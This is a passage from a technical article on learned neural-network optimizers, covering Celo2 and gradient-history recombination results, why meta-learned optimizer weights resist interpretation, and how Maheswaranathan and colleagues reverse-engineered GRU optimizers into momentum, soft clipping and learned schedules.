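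| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| A magnitude output as well as a direction | 3.900 |
| Slower average of squared gradients (0.999 instead of 0.95) | 3.893 |

Task augmentation made the largest difference. Celo2-base normalizes both its inputs and its output, so rescaling the parameters by $\tau$ is practically the same as multiplying the learning rate by $\tau$. The augmentation therefore selects for update directions that work over a wide range of step sizes, which fits the observation that Celo2 tolerates higher learning rates after meta-training with augmentation. The optimizer has the same form with or without augmentation, so this gain comes entirely from better meta-parameters.

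Most of the other changes are to parts that people designed. Some made the learned network less flexible and improved the result. The MLP did better without a magnitude output, and with 8 units rather than 32. Meta-training used only tiny images, but the researchers chose the settings partly by comparing designs by their loss on a language model, so the success on larger language models is not purely a transfer from images.

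A comparison with Muon better isolates the effect of the learned part. Moudgil and colleagues used the version of Celo2 that has Muon's scaling factor and differs from Muon only in orthogonalizing the MLP's output instead of the momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 ended with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final difference of 0.0005 is too small to mean much without repeated runs. With its default scaling, Celo2 ended at 3.3679, slightly worse than Muon.

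In this setting, the MLP did only about as well as momentum, but this shows that a rule meta-trained on 8×8 pictures can replace momentum in a language model. Celo2-base, which has neither orthogonalization nor AdamW, also trained the 124-million-parameter model stably. However, Muon's hand-designed step could account for most of Celo2's advantage over AdamW on large models, so we can't infer much about the learned part from that advantage. Huang and colleagues improved Celo2's meta-training with ELO, but found that their learned optimizers still generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

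### Recombining past gradients

In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restricted the learned part in another way. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate periods. After seven steps, for example, it holds the latest gradient, the average of the two before it and the average of the four before those. A network with about 37,000 weights assigns each average a coefficient, and the update is the weighted sum:

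$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_{h} \alpha_h S_h$$

Here $S_h$ is the average for period $h$ and $\alpha_h$ is its coefficient. Each group of up to 256 parameters shares the same coefficients, so the network runs once per group. Momentum also adds up past gradients, but its weights decline at a fixed rate. This network can shift weight between recent and older gradients at every step.

Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps. The learned optimizer then trained a small BERT-type language model for 100,000 steps to a validation loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. On a small GPT model, the difference was only 0.018. When the learned optimizer trained these two language models, Adam still updated the embeddings and the output layer. Across nine combinations of graph networks and datasets, average test accuracy was 76.5% with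 the learned optimizer and 73.8% with Adam.

These results show transfer to runs hundreds of times longer than those in meta-training, but not an advantage over a well-tuned optimizer, because Choi and colleagues deliberately used default settings for every baseline to compare the optimizers as a user would find them. Part of the gain on BERT also depends on a very long history. With a history of only 63 steps, the loss was 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's. The full history took 301 megabytes, compared with 35 for Adam. When the learned optimizer updated all parameters, a training step took 1.1 times as long as with Adam on BERT and 2.3 times as long on GPT, where the loss improved least.

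## Why the weights do not show the algorithm

Loss curves show how well a learned optimizer trains other networks, but not how it turns gradients into updates. The complete rule is available, however. Metz and colleagues published VeLO's weights, and the 197 meta-parameters of their earlier MLP optimizer would fit on a page. Yet Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, call learned rules black boxes, and *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) similarly criticizes learned optimizers' opaque internal states.

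Anyone with the weights can compute the next update by running the network, but the weights do not provide a description short enough for a person to predict the update without running it. Several features of how people build and train these optimizers make such a description hard to find.

### The coordinates of the state are arbitrary

Take a made-up optimizer that stores two numbers per parameter, $h_1$ and $h_2$. At each step it computes

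$$h' = A h + b\,g, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(h'_1 + h'_2), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both numbers start at zero, they stay equal, because $A$ and $b$ treat them alike. Call their common value $v$. Each step multiplies $v$ by $0.7 + 0.2$ and adds the gradient:

$$v' = 0.9\,v + g, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\alpha\, v'$$

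This is exactly momentum with a coefficient of 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and gradients of 4 and then 0.04, the state becomes (4, 4) and then (3.64, 3.64), and the parameter falls by 0.4 and then 0.364, as it does under ordinary momentum. The coefficient 0.9 is an eigenvalue of $A$, the factor by which $A$ multiplies a state whose two numbers are equal, but it is not one of the entries of $A$. The other eigenvalue, 0.5, multiplies the difference between the two numbers, and that difference does not affect the output.

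Infinitely many other sets of weights compute the same updates. Each row of this table is momentum with a coefficient of 0.9:

| Rows of $A$ | $b$ | Readout weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | $(-\alpha,\ 0)$ |
| (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) | (1, 1) | $(-\alpha/2,\ -\alpha/2)$ |
| (1.3, −0.8) and (0.4, 0.1) | (2, 1) | $(-\alpha,\ \alpha)$ |

The optimizer only keeps a velocity, but someone who inspected the weights (1.3, −0.8) might conclude that one unit amplifies its own value by 30% per step while the other holds it back. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $h$ by $Mh$, $A$ by $MAM^{-1}$ and $b$ by $Mb$, with a matching change to the readout, gives another version of the optimizer that behaves identically. For a state of 20 numbers, $M$ has 400 entries to choose freely. Engineers who fit models with an internal state know this well, and *Improved Initialization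 of State-Space Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) mentions it as a familiar fact.

An LSTM has less exact freedom of this kind because it applies its gates and curved functions to each unit separately, so a transformation that mixes two units would generally change what it computes. Some exact freedom remains in any network. According to *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020), one can swap the hidden units of a simple tanh network or flip their signs, as long as the connected weights change to match. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes how ReLU networks also allow rescaling. For example, dividing a unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. The MLP optimizer has two hidden layers of 4 ReLU units, which gives it 576 equivalent orderings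 and eight scale factors that can be chosen freely, so a large weight in it is not necessarily an important one.

A gated network can also spread a velocity over many units, almost as freely as the linear example, when its values are small and its gates barely change. Tanh is almost a straight line for small values (the tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997), so the network is then nearly linear. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found momentum in their trained optimizers along directions of the state space, which can involve many units at once.

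### The inputs overlap

The MLP optimizer has no learned memory, and each of its running averages has a known formula. Its inputs are ambiguous in a different way, because they overlap. Metz and colleagues list 39 inputs, but the program computes them all from 13 quantities and some scale factors shared across a tensor. The 13 quantities are the gradient, the parameter's value, three momenta, the average squared gradient, six row and column averages, and the step count.

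The three momenta average the same gradients over different spans, with decay rates that are typically near 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been falling by 0.001 per step for a long time and is now 4. The momenta lag behind it by 9, 99 and 999 steps, so before normalization they are 4.009, 4.099 and 4.999. The following weightings all give 4.099:

| Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.99 | Weight on 0.999 | Noise compared with the top row |
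|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 0 | 1/11 | about 3 times |
| 10 | −10 | 1 | about 28 times |

For any steadily drifting gradient, the bottom row gives the same result as the middle average alone, even though it looks like a comparison between the recent trend and an older one. Batch noise affects the three differently, as the last column shows for noise that is independent from step to step. Meta-training can therefore narrow the choice of weights when the tasks are noisy, but not when they are smooth.

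Other overlaps remain even with noise. Each momentum enters three times, once unchanged and twice with different divisors. If all parameters in a tensor have similar squared-gradient averages, the divisors are nearly the same everywhere, so normalizing across the tensor removes them and leaves three practically identical inputs. Judging by the weights, one network might seem to use plain momentum, another Adam's ratio and a third Adafactor's, although they would make the same updates on that tensor. Five of the eleven time inputs also become identical during training. They have all reached 1 by step 1,000, and their weights then only add to the biases.

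These examples follow from the formulas for the inputs, not from an analysis of trained weights. Metz and colleagues' comparison of inputs is consistent with them, since Adafactor's averages with a few momenta worked as well as the full squared-gradient averages.

Overlap between the averages is partly a design choice. Choi and colleagues average gradients over separate periods, so no gradient counts twice. Their network also gives the periods non-negative shares that add up to 1, then multiplies them all by a common factor, so a weighting such as (10, −10, 1) is impossible. But if the gradient hardly changes, the averages are nearly equal and the shares again make little difference to the update.

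### VeLO writes its rule during the run

In the MLP optimizer, the same 190 weights and biases process every parameter at every step. VeLO has no such fixed set, because its LSTM's coefficients $c_k$ blend the bank of weight sets $W_k$ into a new MLP for each tensor at each step:

$$W = 100 \sum_k c_k W_k$$

Training a model with 100 tensors for 10,000 steps can involve a million different MLPs, one for each tensor at each step. The coefficients depend on the history of the loss, the gradients and the other tensors, so the optimizer's stored weights alone do not determine which MLPs will appear.

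Studying the sets in the bank one by one would not reveal the algorithm either, because blending weights is different from blending outputs. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input by $w$, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by $u$. With $w = u = 1$, it passes positive inputs and blocks negative ones. With $w = u = -1$, it passes negative inputs and blocks positive ones. For an input of 2, the two networks output 2 and 0, which average to 1. But averaging their weights gives $w = u = 0$, and that network always outputs zero. The conclusion about VeLO is inferred from its design, not from measurements of its bank.

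The nn_adam optimizer also changes its rule during the run, but its LSTM sets only Adam's four constants, so recording them shows exactly which version of Adam updated a tensor at a given step. VeLO's coefficients can't be interpreted this way. A researcher could save and study one of the generated MLPs, but the result would describe only one tensor at one step. Metz and colleagues left reverse engineering VeLO as an open question.

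### The effect of a weight depends on the task

A learned optimizer's update changes the parameters of the network it is training, which changes the gradient the optimizer receives for its next update. Because of this loop, the same optimizer weight can have opposite effects on different tasks.

Even momentum on a one-parameter quadratic shows this. The loss is $cx^2/2$, where $c$ is the curvature, and the learning rate is 1. The table gives the approximate number of steps until $x$ is a thousandth of its starting value.

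| Curvature $c$ | Momentum 0 | Momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 690 | 130 |
| 1 | 1 | 130 |
| 3 | diverges | 145 |

A common way to study part of a network is to remove it and measure what changes. Removing the momentum at a curvature of 0.01 would suggest that its purpose is to speed up training. At a curvature of 1, momentum would seem to slow training down, and at 3 it would seem to prevent divergence. The momentum weight (0.9) and the optimizer's arithmetic are the same in all three cases.

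A researcher can break the feedback loop between updates and gradients by feeding the optimizer a recorded sequence of gradients. This isolates a weight's immediate effect on the updates. But the recorded gradients do not respond to those updates, so the experiment cannot show whether changing the weight would help or harm a real training run.

### The meta-loss does not reward legibility

Hand-written rules are easy to read partly because people wrote them for other people. The meta-loss depends only on the training runs, so all three versions of momentum in the first table get the same score, and meta-training does not favor the one where 0.9 is visible.

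Weight decay on the meta-parameters, which Harrison and colleagues used for stability, does not solve this because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which can be the same for both versions. The squares in $A$ add up to 1.06 in both the diagonal version and the version with 0.7 and 0.2, and rescaling the diagonal version's state makes the sums for the other weights equal too. A penalty on absolute values would favor the diagonal version, with a sum of 1.4 instead of 1.8. Researchers could therefore reward some kinds of simplicity, but they would have to add that to the objective, and it might reduce performance.

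Optimizers with similar meta-losses can differ in what they do, as well as in how their weights are arranged. Metz and colleagues meta-trained several designs repeatedly from different random starting weights. Optimizers that differed only in their starting weights performed similarly on the meta-training task, but their results on other tasks varied widely. The optimizers must have learned different rules, because swapping units or changing coordinates would preserve the updates on every task. A correct reading of one trained optimizer may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture and a similar meta-loss.

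### What a rule computes and why it works

Hand-designed optimizers are not fully understood either. Researchers still disagree about why Adam trains language models so much better than SGD. Proposed explanations include the imbalance between common and rare words, the curvature of transformers' losses, and the batch size. The title of *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) rejects the idea of a single cause, and *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) examines the role of large effective learning rates. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) cites several proofs that Adam can fail to converge, for instance when its learning rate does not shrink toward zero.

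Researchers don't fully understand why Adam works, but they know what it computes. Its formula takes a few lines, and a person can work out an update by hand. For a learned optimizer, both what it computes and why it works are open questions.

Knowing what a rule computes is useful even when nobody can fully explain its success. The proofs about Adam's convergence start from its formula. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also note that later researchers have been able to find and correct flaws in hand-designed optimizers because they understood the mechanisms. In the original Adam, for example, a weight decay term added to the gradient was also divided by $\sqrt{\hat s}$, and AdamW moved the decay outside that division. It would be much harder to notice such a flaw in a table of 197 weights, or to know which weights to change.

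### Why a small rule is still hard to plot

The MLPs in recent optimizers are tiny (Celo2's has two hidden layers of 8 units each), so it may seem possible to ignore the weights and plot the output against the inputs.

A curve or surface can completely show an update rule with one or two inputs, such as gradient descent. A third input requires a series of surfaces. With more inputs, every plot has to hold some of them fixed, and the picture depends on the values chosen. A rule with 39 inputs has 741 pairs to plot, and each plot has to fix the other 37 inputs.

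A single plot that varies one input and holds the others fixed can be misleading. Suppose a rule outputs the amount by which the short momentum exceeds the long one, and zero otherwise. If a plot fixes the long momentum at 3 and varies the short one from −2 to 2, the output stays at zero, and the short momentum seems to have no effect. If the long momentum is fixed at −3 instead, the output rises in a straight line.

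Many slices also show situations that cannot occur. The gradient is part of every momentum and squared-gradient average, so it cannot change while all the other inputs stay the same. A better plot varies the new gradient, lets the program update the averages, and records the change in the parameter. The resulting curve, the update function, is exact for one optimizer state, but the MLP optimizer has a different curve for every combination of the other 12 quantities. Because of the normalization, the curve also depends on the rest of the tensor.

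In Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues orthogonalize and normalize the MLP's output before it becomes the update, which makes the algorithm even harder to read from the weights. If the MLP's outputs form a two-by-two matrix with 4 and 0.04 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, exact orthogonalization turns both diagonal entries into 1. A plot of the MLP would show a hundredfold difference that the actual update does not have.

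The 4-unit MLP is small enough to describe completely with a list of linear formulas. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and for a fixed pattern of on and off units, the MLP's outputs are weighted sums of its inputs plus constants. Its eight hidden units allow at most 256 patterns, many of which may never occur, so the list needs at most 256 formulas. But each formula would have up to 39 coefficients per output, and because the inputs overlap, those coefficients would be hard to interpret even if only a few patterns mattered.

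### What would count as reading the algorithm

Zheng and colleagues define the interpretability of a learned optimizer as how well its behavior fits what experts know about optimization, or how well practitioners can understand it. A familiar-sounding explanation could meet this definition and still be wrong. They also aim to turn the network into a formula that performs as well, which is a stricter standard.

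First, it should be possible to replace the network with a simpler rule, one that a person can use to calculate an update and explain term by term, without making training worse. The comparison has to use complete training runs because each update affects the optimizer's later inputs, so small errors can build up. The two runs should reach the same loss equally fast, but they need not end with the same parameters, since even tiny changes in the learning rate can lead to different networks.

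Second, the simpler rule should predict where the network will fail on new tasks before anyone runs it on them. Showing that the rule can replace the network on familiar tasks is not enough, because very different rules can behave alike there. For example, a network that computes $\Delta\theta = -0.1\tanh(g)$ could be mistaken for gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. For gradients below 0.1 in size, the two updates differ by at most about 0.3%, so on tasks with small gradients the replacement would seem perfect. They behave very differently on the loss $15x^2$, whose gradient is $30x$, starting from $x = 1$. Gradient descent multiplies $x$ by −2 at every step and diverges. The network never moves $x$ by more than 0.1 per step, so it brings $x$ close to the minimum and then jumps back and forth between about −0.043 and 0.043. The gradient descent rule predicts divergence, when the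 network only fails to settle at the minimum, because the rule omits the gradient clipping that $\tanh$ provides.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues came close to meeting the first part for one optimizer, which had learned little more than momentum. For the others, they identified several mechanisms but wrote that they still lacked "a holistic picture" of how these fit together.

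## Reverse engineering small learned optimizers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied how the optimizer state moves during a run and how each state changes the response to the next gradient. They paid little attention to individual weights. Their study first appeared in November 2020, and the final version followed in December 2021. They also released the trained optimizers and their analysis code.

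### Four optimizers with a single input

Each optimizer is a network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. As in the 2016 design, every parameter has its own copy. Each unit stores one number $h$. At every step, the network uses the new gradient and the old state to compute a candidate value $c$ between −1 and 1 and a gate $z$ between 0 and 1. The stored number then moves part of the way toward the candidate:

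$$h' = (1-z)\,h + z\,c$$

The change in the parameter is a weighted sum of the new values, $w^{\top}h'$. In the 2020 workshop version, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used 256 units, which gives about 200,000 weights. They saw similar mechanisms with 64 and 128 units.

This network has a thousand times as many weights as the 197-parameter MLP optimizer, but its input is much simpler. Each copy receives only the current gradient of its own parameter, with no running averages, step count or loss. If the network behaves like momentum or follows a schedule, meta-training must have built that behavior into how its state changes.

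The researchers meta-trained one optimizer for each of four tasks, in runs of 200 steps:

| Task | What the optimizer adjusts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | The coefficients of a random quadratic problem | 5 |
| Rosenbrock function | The position of a point in a curved valley | 2 |
| Two moons | A network with three hidden layers that separates two crescents of points | 8,577 |
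| MNIST | A convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits | 82,250 |

The Rosenbrock function, a common test for optimizers, is $(1-x)^2 + 100\,(y-x^2)^2$. Its valley has steep sides and a gently sloping floor that leads to the minimum at $x = y = 1$. Only the MNIST task uses random batches, of 100 pictures each, so it is the only one with noisy gradients.

The meta-loss was the average training loss over the run. On every task, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, each with the best of 2,500 settings for that task. On linear regression, it won because its loss was lower early in the run, while tuned momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run. Each learned optimizer was tested on new problems from the distribution it had trained on, so these results are not evidence of transfer. They show that the learned optimizers had learned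 something the tuned rules lacked, at least on the average loss.

### Plotting the update function

Because each copy has only one input, a single curve describes everything it can do next from a given state. This curve is the update function:

$$\Delta\theta(g) = w^{\top} F(h, g)$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues first plotted it for rules whose workings everyone knows. With the formulas from the first section, the curves are:

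| Rule | Update function | Value at zero gradient | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $-\alpha g$ | 0 | $\alpha$ |
| Momentum | $\beta v - \alpha g$ | $\beta v$ | $\alpha$ |
| RMSProp | $-\alpha g / \sqrt{0.9\,s + 0.1\,g^2}$ | 0 | $\alpha / \sqrt{0.9\,s}$ |

The effective learning rate is the slope of the curve at zero gradient. For gradient descent, the curve is always the same straight line. Changing momentum's velocity $v$ moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Changing RMSProp's average $s$ makes the curve steeper or flatter, but it still passes through zero.

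The same comparison works when the state consists of 256 numbers that mean nothing individually. A researcher can move the state in some direction and check whether the curve shifts, tilts or bends. A shift resembles the effect of momentum, and a tilt resembles a change in the learning rate.

### Finding the states that stay put

An update function describes one state, but not which states occur or how one leads to the next. To find this out, the researchers used a method that Sussillo and Barak (2012) used in *Opening the Black Box* to study how trained recurrent networks carry out their tasks. The method is to look for fixed points, which are states that do not change while the input is constant.

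Momentum's fixed points are easy to calculate. If the gradient is zero, the velocity fades until it reaches zero and stays there. If the gradient is always 4, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the velocity settles at −4, because $0.9 \times (-4) - 0.4 = -4$. A GRU has no such formula, so a program has to search:

1. Hold the gradient at some value $g^*$.
2. Start from a state that the network passes through in ordinary use.
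3. Adjust the state, with the network's weights fixed, to lower $q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, g^*) - h \rVert^2$.
4. Repeat from many starting states, and keep the results where $q$ is practically zero.

The quantity $q$ is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step. Running the network until it settles would find only stable fixed points. The search also finds saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others, and it can find slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero. In a short run, a slow point can be as important as a fixed point, because the state hardly has time to leave it.

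Sussillo and Barak tested the method on networks trained for simple tasks. One network of 1,000 units had to store three bits, which input pulses could flip. Starting the search from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and there were saddle points between them. To check whether a saddle point controlled the switch from one memory to another, they gradually strengthened the input pulse. The network's state came closer to the saddle point and then crossed over to the other memory. They had deliberately chosen simple tasks, and cautioned that the method might not help with more complicated ones.

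### How the network turns into momentum

Near a fixed point, a linear approximation describes the network well. Let $h^*$ be a fixed point for a gradient of zero. Then, for nearby states and small gradients,

$$F(h, g) \approx h^* + J\,(h - h^*) + b\,g$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian. With 256 units, it has 256 rows and 256 columns, and each entry is the rate at which one unit's new value changes with one unit's old value. The vector $b$ holds each unit's response to the gradient.

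These 256 equations are tangled together because every unit can affect every other. The eigenvectors of $J$ separate them. For an eigenvalue $\beta_j$, there is a left eigenvector $\ell_j$ with $\ell_j^{\top} J = \beta_j \ell_j^{\top}$. Let $u_j = \ell_j^{\top}(h - h^*)$, which measures how far the state has moved in one particular pattern, called a mode. Multiplying the approximation by $\ell_j^{\top}$ gives

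$$u_j' = \beta_j\, u_j + (\ell_j^{\top} b)\, g$$

Each mode now depends only on its own past and on the gradient. The last step is to work out how much each mode contributes to the update. If $r_j$ is the matching right eigenvector, scaled so that $\ell_j^{\top} r_j = 1$, the contribution is $v_j = (w^{\top} r_j)\, u_j$, and

$$v_j' = \beta_j\, v_j - \alpha_j\, g, \qquad \alpha_j = -(w^{\top} r_j)(\ell_j^{\top} b), \qquad \Delta\theta \approx \sum_j v_j'$$

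The first equation is ordinary momentum. Near the fixed point, the network is therefore a sum of 256 momentum rules, each with its own coefficient and learning rate. The sum also contains a constant, $w^{\top} h^*$, which has to be close to zero, or the parameter would drift without any gradient. (In the appendix by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, one equation of this derivation has a plus sign where a minus belongs, but the slip affects only a constant.)

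Some eigenvalues are complex numbers. These come in pairs, and each pair's contribution oscillates as it fades. Their shared absolute value determines how fast the contribution fades.

A mode affects the update only if the gradient excites it and the readout uses it. For example, in the previous section's two-number version of momentum, the mode with eigenvalue 0.5 had a learning rate of zero. The method's main advantage over reading the weights is that every $\beta_j$ and $\alpha_j$ stays the same when the coordinates of the state change, even though such a change can hide momentum from anyone who inspects the weights.

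Suppose two modes matter, one with a coefficient of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the other with 0.5 and 0.4. Gradients of 4 and then 0.04 lower the parameter as follows:

| Step | Slow mode (0.9) | Fast mode (0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient 4) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 (gradient 0.04) | 0.364 | 0.816 | 1.18 |
| 12 (zero gradient since step 2) | 0.127 | 0.001 | 0.128 |

The fast mode produces most of the first step, but after ten steps without a gradient only the slow mode still moves the parameter.

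A hand-designed optimizer already worked this way. *Aggregated Momentum* (Lucas, Sun and colleagues, 2018) keeps several velocities with different coefficients and moves the parameters by their average. With the recommended coefficients of 0, 0.9 and 0.99, a steady gradient builds up to 1, 10 and 100 times its own size. The velocity with the largest coefficient gains speed along the floor of a ravine. When the parameters overshoot the minimum, the velocities with smaller coefficients reverse first and counteract it, which dampens the oscillation. On a network that compresses and reconstructs MNIST digits, this rule reached a training loss of 1.39, compared with 2.51 for ordinary momentum and 1.44 for Adam. The linearized GRU is more general because it can give each velocity its own learning rate.

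### An optimizer that recovered tuned momentum

On linear regression, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that one learned optimizer behaved very much like tuned momentum and performed about as well. This is the clearest result, though the optimizer was not the best one.

They first looked at the states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Although the state had many dimensions, nearly all the variation was along one line. Moving the state along that line shifted the update function up or down, as changing the velocity does in momentum.

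The researchers then found the fixed point and computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there. One mode stood out for its slow decay and large learning rate. Both values matched the best settings found by tuning momentum directly, which the researchers could also derive mathematically for this task. When they ran this mode alone, it reproduced the full network's behavior almost exactly.

This is strong evidence because the simple rule worked in place of the network, rather than just resembling it. The analysis also separates the mechanism, momentum, from the settings that suit these particular regression problems, whereas the network's weights mix the two together. Someone using the rule on a different task could keep momentum and retune the settings.

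The researchers also repeated the analysis at many points during about 5,000 steps of meta-training to track the main mode's learning rate and coefficient as the network approached the optimal values. With more meta-training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum, and the single linear mode no longer explained all of its behavior.

The best learned optimizers for linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons still contained momentum. By the end of a run, the copies of an optimizer running on different parameters had all converged to the same fixed point. One or two modes dominated the dynamics around it, and moving the state along the slow direction shifted the update function. Unlike the constants in hand-designed momentum, the learned coefficient and learning rate hold only near the fixed point.

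In a linear system, the state can only shift the update function, whose slope is always $w^{\top} b$. The remaining mechanisms all involve bends or changes of slope, so they must come from the nonlinear part of the network.

### Soft clipping

The learned update functions are nearly linear for small gradients and flatten out for large ones, so a huge gradient cannot cause a huge step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this a soft form of gradient clipping. They found that the flattening begins at similar gradient sizes throughout the state space.

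The Rosenbrock function shows why clipping helps. Near the corner of the starting region at $x = -2$, $y = -1$, the gradients in $x$ and $y$ are about −4,006 and −1,000. On the valley floor at $x = y = 0$, they are −2 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.002, gradient descent would move $x$ from −2 to 6 in its first step and to about −163 in its second. If the update leveled off at 0.1, the first step would move $x$ only to −1.9, while a gradient of −2 on the valley floor would still produce the full step of 0.004. Clipping therefore permits a higher learning rate along the floor.

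A GRU inevitably clips large gradients because its units store bounded numbers, which limits the size of the update, and its gates and candidates level off as the gradient grows. Meta-training determines where this levelling off begins relative to the gradients that occur. On linear regression, the update changes linearly with the gradient for most gradients, so the optimizer hardly clips at all, but on the Rosenbrock function a small but significant share of gradients are large enough for the update to level off.

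Ordinary clipping keeps the direction of the gradient vector, so at the corner the gradient for $x$ would still be four times as large as the gradient for $y$. The learned rule clips each parameter separately, so if both gradients are on the flat part of the curve, $x$ and $y$ move by nearly the same amount.

RMSProp is a closer match, because it also limits each parameter's step separately. Its divisor includes the new gradient, so with a decay rate of 0.9 the step can never exceed about 3.2 times the learning rate. But the gradient size at which RMSProp's curve bends depends on recent gradients, while the learned curves bend at about the same size regardless. At the same decay rate, RMSProp's bend comes at a gradient of roughly 12 if recent gradients have had a size of 4, and at roughly 0.12 if they have had a size of 0.04.

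A bend at a fixed gradient size can make an optimizer specific to its task. In the plots in *Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, gradients range up to about 5 on linear regression, 1,000 on the Rosenbrock function, 0.05 on two moons and 0.01 on MNIST. An optimizer with a bend suited to MNIST would clip nearly every gradient on the Rosenbrock function. Later designs such as the MLP optimizer avoid this problem by rescaling their inputs.

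### Schedules without a step counter

Only two of the four optimizers, those for linear regression and MNIST, learned a clear learning-rate schedule with a warm-up and a decay. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that on linear regression, the effective learning rate rose for about 25 steps and then fell roughly in a straight line.

The optimizer does not receive the step number, so it has to track time in its state. Meta-training sets the initial state as well as the weights, and puts that state away from the fixed point. Even if every gradient is zero, the state moves toward the fixed point during the run, and its position shows how much time has passed. The path is at right angles to the readout weights, so this movement changes only the slope of the update function and not the parameter.

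A made-up example shows how this can work. Suppose the state includes two numbers, $p$ and $q$, which both start at 1. Each step multiplies $p$ by 0.95 and $q$ by 0.9, and the readout ignores both. If the effective learning rate is $1 + 5(p - q)$, it develops like this:

| Step | $p$ | $q$ | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
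| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

The two numbers decay at different speeds, so the rate rises and then falls. On linear regression, the actual path also lies in a two-dimensional part of the state space, though its shape is more complicated.

A hand-written schedule depends only on the step number. In the learned optimizer, gradients also change the state that produces the schedule, so they can alter the schedule during a run. The researchers isolated the schedule by setting all gradients to zero, so the learning rates in a real run can differ from the curve they obtained.

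A person writing a schedule by hand also sets its length in advance, usually to match the run. The learned schedule reflects only the 200 steps of meta-training. Once the state has settled near the fixed point, the learning rate stops falling, so a longer run would not get a longer decay.

### Learning rates along an S-shaped curve

To learn how the optimizers respond to large gradients, the researchers repeated the search for fixed points with the gradient held at many different values. Each value has its own fixed point. For the optimizers trained on linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons, these points form an S-shaped curve in the state space. Large positive and large negative gradients move the state along opposite arms of the curve.

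The update function flattens toward the end of either arm. If a parameter keeps receiving large gradients of the same sign, its state moves outward and its effective learning rate falls. If the gradients then shrink, the state returns to the middle and the rate rises again.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues noticed that the lowest rates on the curve match the best learning rate for tuned momentum on the same task. They suggest that because momentum's rate never changes, it has to be safe even when the gradient is large. The learned optimizer can use that low rate for large gradients and a higher one elsewhere. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain part of the learned optimizer's advantage.

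RMSProp and Adam also take smaller steps, relative to the gradient, when gradients are large, but the fixed points of hand-designed rules show that the mechanism is different. With a constant gradient $g$, momentum's velocity settles at $-\alpha g/(1-\beta)$. As $g$ varies, these points form a straight line, and the learning rate is the same everywhere on it. Adam's two averages settle at $g$ and $g^2$, which form a parabola. Gradients of 4 and −4 lead to the same average square, 16, so Adam uses the same divisor for both. The learned optimizer stores the sign and size together, as a position on the S, and has no separate record of size.

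The two approaches could respond differently to gradients that alternate between 4 and −4. Adam's average of the squared gradients would stay at 16 and keep the effective learning rate low. In the learned optimizer, the alternating gradients would pull the state toward opposite arms. If the state moved slowly, it would stay near the middle, where the effective learning rate is highest. The fixed points don't show how fast the state approaches them, so we can't tell from them alone whether this happens.

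The learned rate also has limits at both ends, whereas RMSProp's effective learning rate can grow almost without bound as gradients shrink.

The linear approximation suggests a connection between this mechanism and momentum. With a small constant gradient, each mode settles at

$$u_j = \frac{(\ell_j^{\top} b)\, g}{1 - \beta_j}$$

Dividing by $1 - \beta_j$ multiplies a mode by 10 if its coefficient is 0.9, but only by 2 if it is 0.5. The fixed points therefore spread out mainly along the slow mode, which carries momentum. The middle of the S should run along nearly the same line as the velocity, and the network stops being linear in the arms. The published plots fit this, since the momentum and S-curve plots use the same two principal components on each of the three tasks. If so, the network uses one memory both to build up velocity and to adjust the learning rate, while Adam uses two separate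 averages. A steady gradient builds up velocity and, once the state is far enough out, also lowers the learning rate.

### The exceptions on MNIST

When the gradient is zero, all states end up at one fixed point on the other tasks, but the MNIST optimizer has a line of fixed points, and different parameters settle at different places on it. The effective learning rate changes along the line, from close to zero to several times the typical value.

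The Jacobian has an eigenvalue of about 1 in the direction of the line, so a position on the line barely decays. Each parameter can therefore keep its own learning rate for the rest of the run, even if its gradients shrink to zero. Adam's running average of squared gradients would decay in that case, but with the usual coefficient of 0.999 it keeps 82% of its value over 200 steps, so the practical difference may be small in runs of this length.

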